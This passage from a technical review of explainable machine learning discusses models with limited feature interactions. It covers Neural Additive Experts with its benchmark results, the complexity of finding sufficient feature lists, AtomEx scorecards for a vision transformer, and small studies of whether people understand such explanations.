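Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, kept one term per feature but let the other features adjust it. Each feature has several small networks, called experts, that see only that feature. A gate that sees all the features decides how much weight each expert gets:

output = constant + Σᵢ Σₖ rᵢₖ(all features) × gᵢₖ(xᵢ)

Here gᵢₖ is expert k for feature i and rᵢₖ is its weight. In the synergy bicycle network, the wheel could have one expert that adds 1 and another that adds 3, with the gate selecting the second when the frame is visible. The wheel would then score 3 and the frame 2 in the full picture. However, the model could produce the same outputs by always giving the wheel 1 and raising the frame's term from 2 to 4 when the wheel is visible. The two versions are equally accurate but give the wheel and frame different scores in the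 full picture.

The team compared the model with purely additive models, models with terms for pairs of features, and unrestricted models such as XGBoost. The table gives the best result for each type of model on six tabular datasets. The error on Housing is the root mean squared error.

| Dataset and measure | Additive | With pairs | Neural Additive Experts | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
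| Housing, error (lower is better) | 0.558 | 0.476 | 0.451 | 0.443 |
| Year, mean squared error (lower is better) | 85.09 | 79.01 | 78.66 | 76.21 |
| MIMIC-II, AUC | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.844 |
| MIMIC-III, AUC | 0.814 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.828 |
| Income, AUC | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Credit, AUC | 0.982 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.981 |

Interactions made a large difference on Housing, a smaller one on Year and the two hospital datasets, and almost none on Income and Credit, where a purely additive model would be good enough.

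A penalty on disagreement among a feature's experts makes the model more additive. Xiong and colleagues measured additivity as the share of the variation in a feature's term that the feature's own value explains, averaged over features. On Housing, raising the penalty from its normal setting increased additivity from 0.56 to 0.90 and then 1.00, but it also increased error from 0.451 to 0.515 and then 0.582.

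Xiong and colleagues count n plots to inspect for a model with n features, compared with about n² for a model that includes pairs of features. Each plot shows how widely a feature's effect can vary with the other features, but not which of them cause the variation. For longitude, the range of possible effects is wide between −120 and −119 degrees, and most houses lie near the bottom of it. A separate plot of longitude and latitude together explains the range by showing that coastal locations raise prices, while inland areas at the same longitude may lower them.

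### Guarantees when interactions are limited

Another kind of explanation lists features that are enough to determine a prediction. As long as those features keep their values, the label must stay the same however the others vary within a set range. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) asked how hard it is to find the smallest such list for a model that sums small networks, each taking only a few features as input.

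For a purely additive model, the number of checks grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Each check uses software that can prove a property of a network for a whole range of inputs. Refaeli and colleagues proved that once the terms can combine even a small, fixed number of features, the problem is as hard, in the worst case, as it is for an unrestricted network. The number of checks can then grow exponentially, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

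Two restrictions make the problem manageable again. One is to require a stronger guarantee, which must hold even if a shared feature takes different values in different terms. Suppose changing x₂ from 0 to 1 moves one term from −2 to 3 and another from 3 to −2. The sum is 1 either way, so x₂ can't change its sign. But if x₂ can be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, both terms are −2 and the sum is −4. This guarantee is easier to check but may require a longer list of features. The lists were shorter on average than those from two simpler search methods on only four of nine tabular datasets.

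The other restriction is on the interactions. Features that share a term are linked, and the method works well if every cluster of linked features is small. With small clusters, its average list was the shortest on all nine datasets. On the credit dataset HELOC, the average list contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for the simpler methods, and took about 12 minutes to find instead of 50 minutes or more. The search became much harder to complete with terms of up to four features.

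This condition would be difficult to meet for photographs. Even if each patch interacts only with its neighbours, those interactions link all 196 patches into one cluster.

### A scorecard for a vision transformer

AtomEx, by Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), replaces the heatmap with a short list of visual parts, each worth a number of points. For one class at a time, it uses a vision transformer's internal features to sort areas of a photo into recurring groups, such as windows or wheels. A group's points are added if it covers enough of the photo, and the photo is assigned to the class if the total is high enough. In one example, the threshold for "school bus" is 5 points. A photo of a bus scores 14, and a photo of an ambulance scores 2 for its wheels.

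Over 20 randomly chosen classes, the scorecards matched the transformer's answers 98.4% of the time, with yes and no answers weighted equally. Nearly all the scorecards used four to six groups. But most of the photos in the "no" set were easy to reject. When the "no" photos came from the five most similar classes, the scorecards correctly rejected only 62% of them, and only 16% for beagles.

Tredowicz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to imitate the vision transformer's yes-or-no answers. The network's only input is a map of where each group lies. They report that an additive model explains 99.97% of the variance in this network's logit, not the transformer's, when they keep or remove different groups.

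That small network is nearly additive by design. It has three layers of 3-by-3 filters, then averages over the whole map and takes a weighted sum. With filters that move one position at a time, groups can interact only where they fall within the same window, about 28 pixels across, much as in a BagNet. The figure helps to explain why a short scorecard can replace the small network, but it isn't evidence of how additive the transformer is.

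When the team edited photos by replacing a group that counted towards the class with pixels from another image, the small network's score and the transformer's moved in the same direction 72% of the time for beagles and 77% for school buses. But when such edits changed the transformer's answer, the small network's answer also changed in only 2% to 4% of cases. The scorecards also rarely reflected these changes. They predict the transformer's answers well on ordinary photos but do not reproduce how it responds to missing parts.

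### What readers have to follow

A usable explanation has to leave out nearly all interactions between features or merge them into groups, because there are too many to read. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, which would take 40 years to read at one a second. Cutting the photo into 196 patches still leaves 19,110 pairs and more than 1.2 million triples.

Merging features hides how the features in a group contribute. In the synergy bicycle network, a group of wheel and frame scores 5, which is correct for the full picture, but readers can't tell from that score that the wheel alone adds 1 and the frame alone adds 2.

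The groups also depend on the method. For a photo of a duck on the sea, MoXI selected patches of both duck and sea when adding patches, but only patches of the duck when removing them. Both groups are reasonable, because the model can recognise the duck from the first group alone and has difficulty without the second. AtomEx's groups varied with the random start of training. Between two runs, the areas that counted towards a class overlapped by 0.55 for beagles and 0.75 for school buses, where 1 means identical areas.

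Apart from the ten-person study of Taylor-CAM, there is little evidence so far that groups of features help people understand a network better. A larger test by You et al. used 100 photos, each judged by three online workers. The workers saw an explanation for each of four classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. Most methods did about equally well, and the uncertainty was too large to tell which was best.

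For each of three classes, Tredowicz and colleagues asked 30 people to study a scorecard with six solved examples and then predict the transformer's answers for eight new photos. They were right 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On photos of the class itself, they were right 79.3% of the time. On photos where the scorecard and the transformer disagreed, they usually followed the scorecard and were right only 30.0% of the time.
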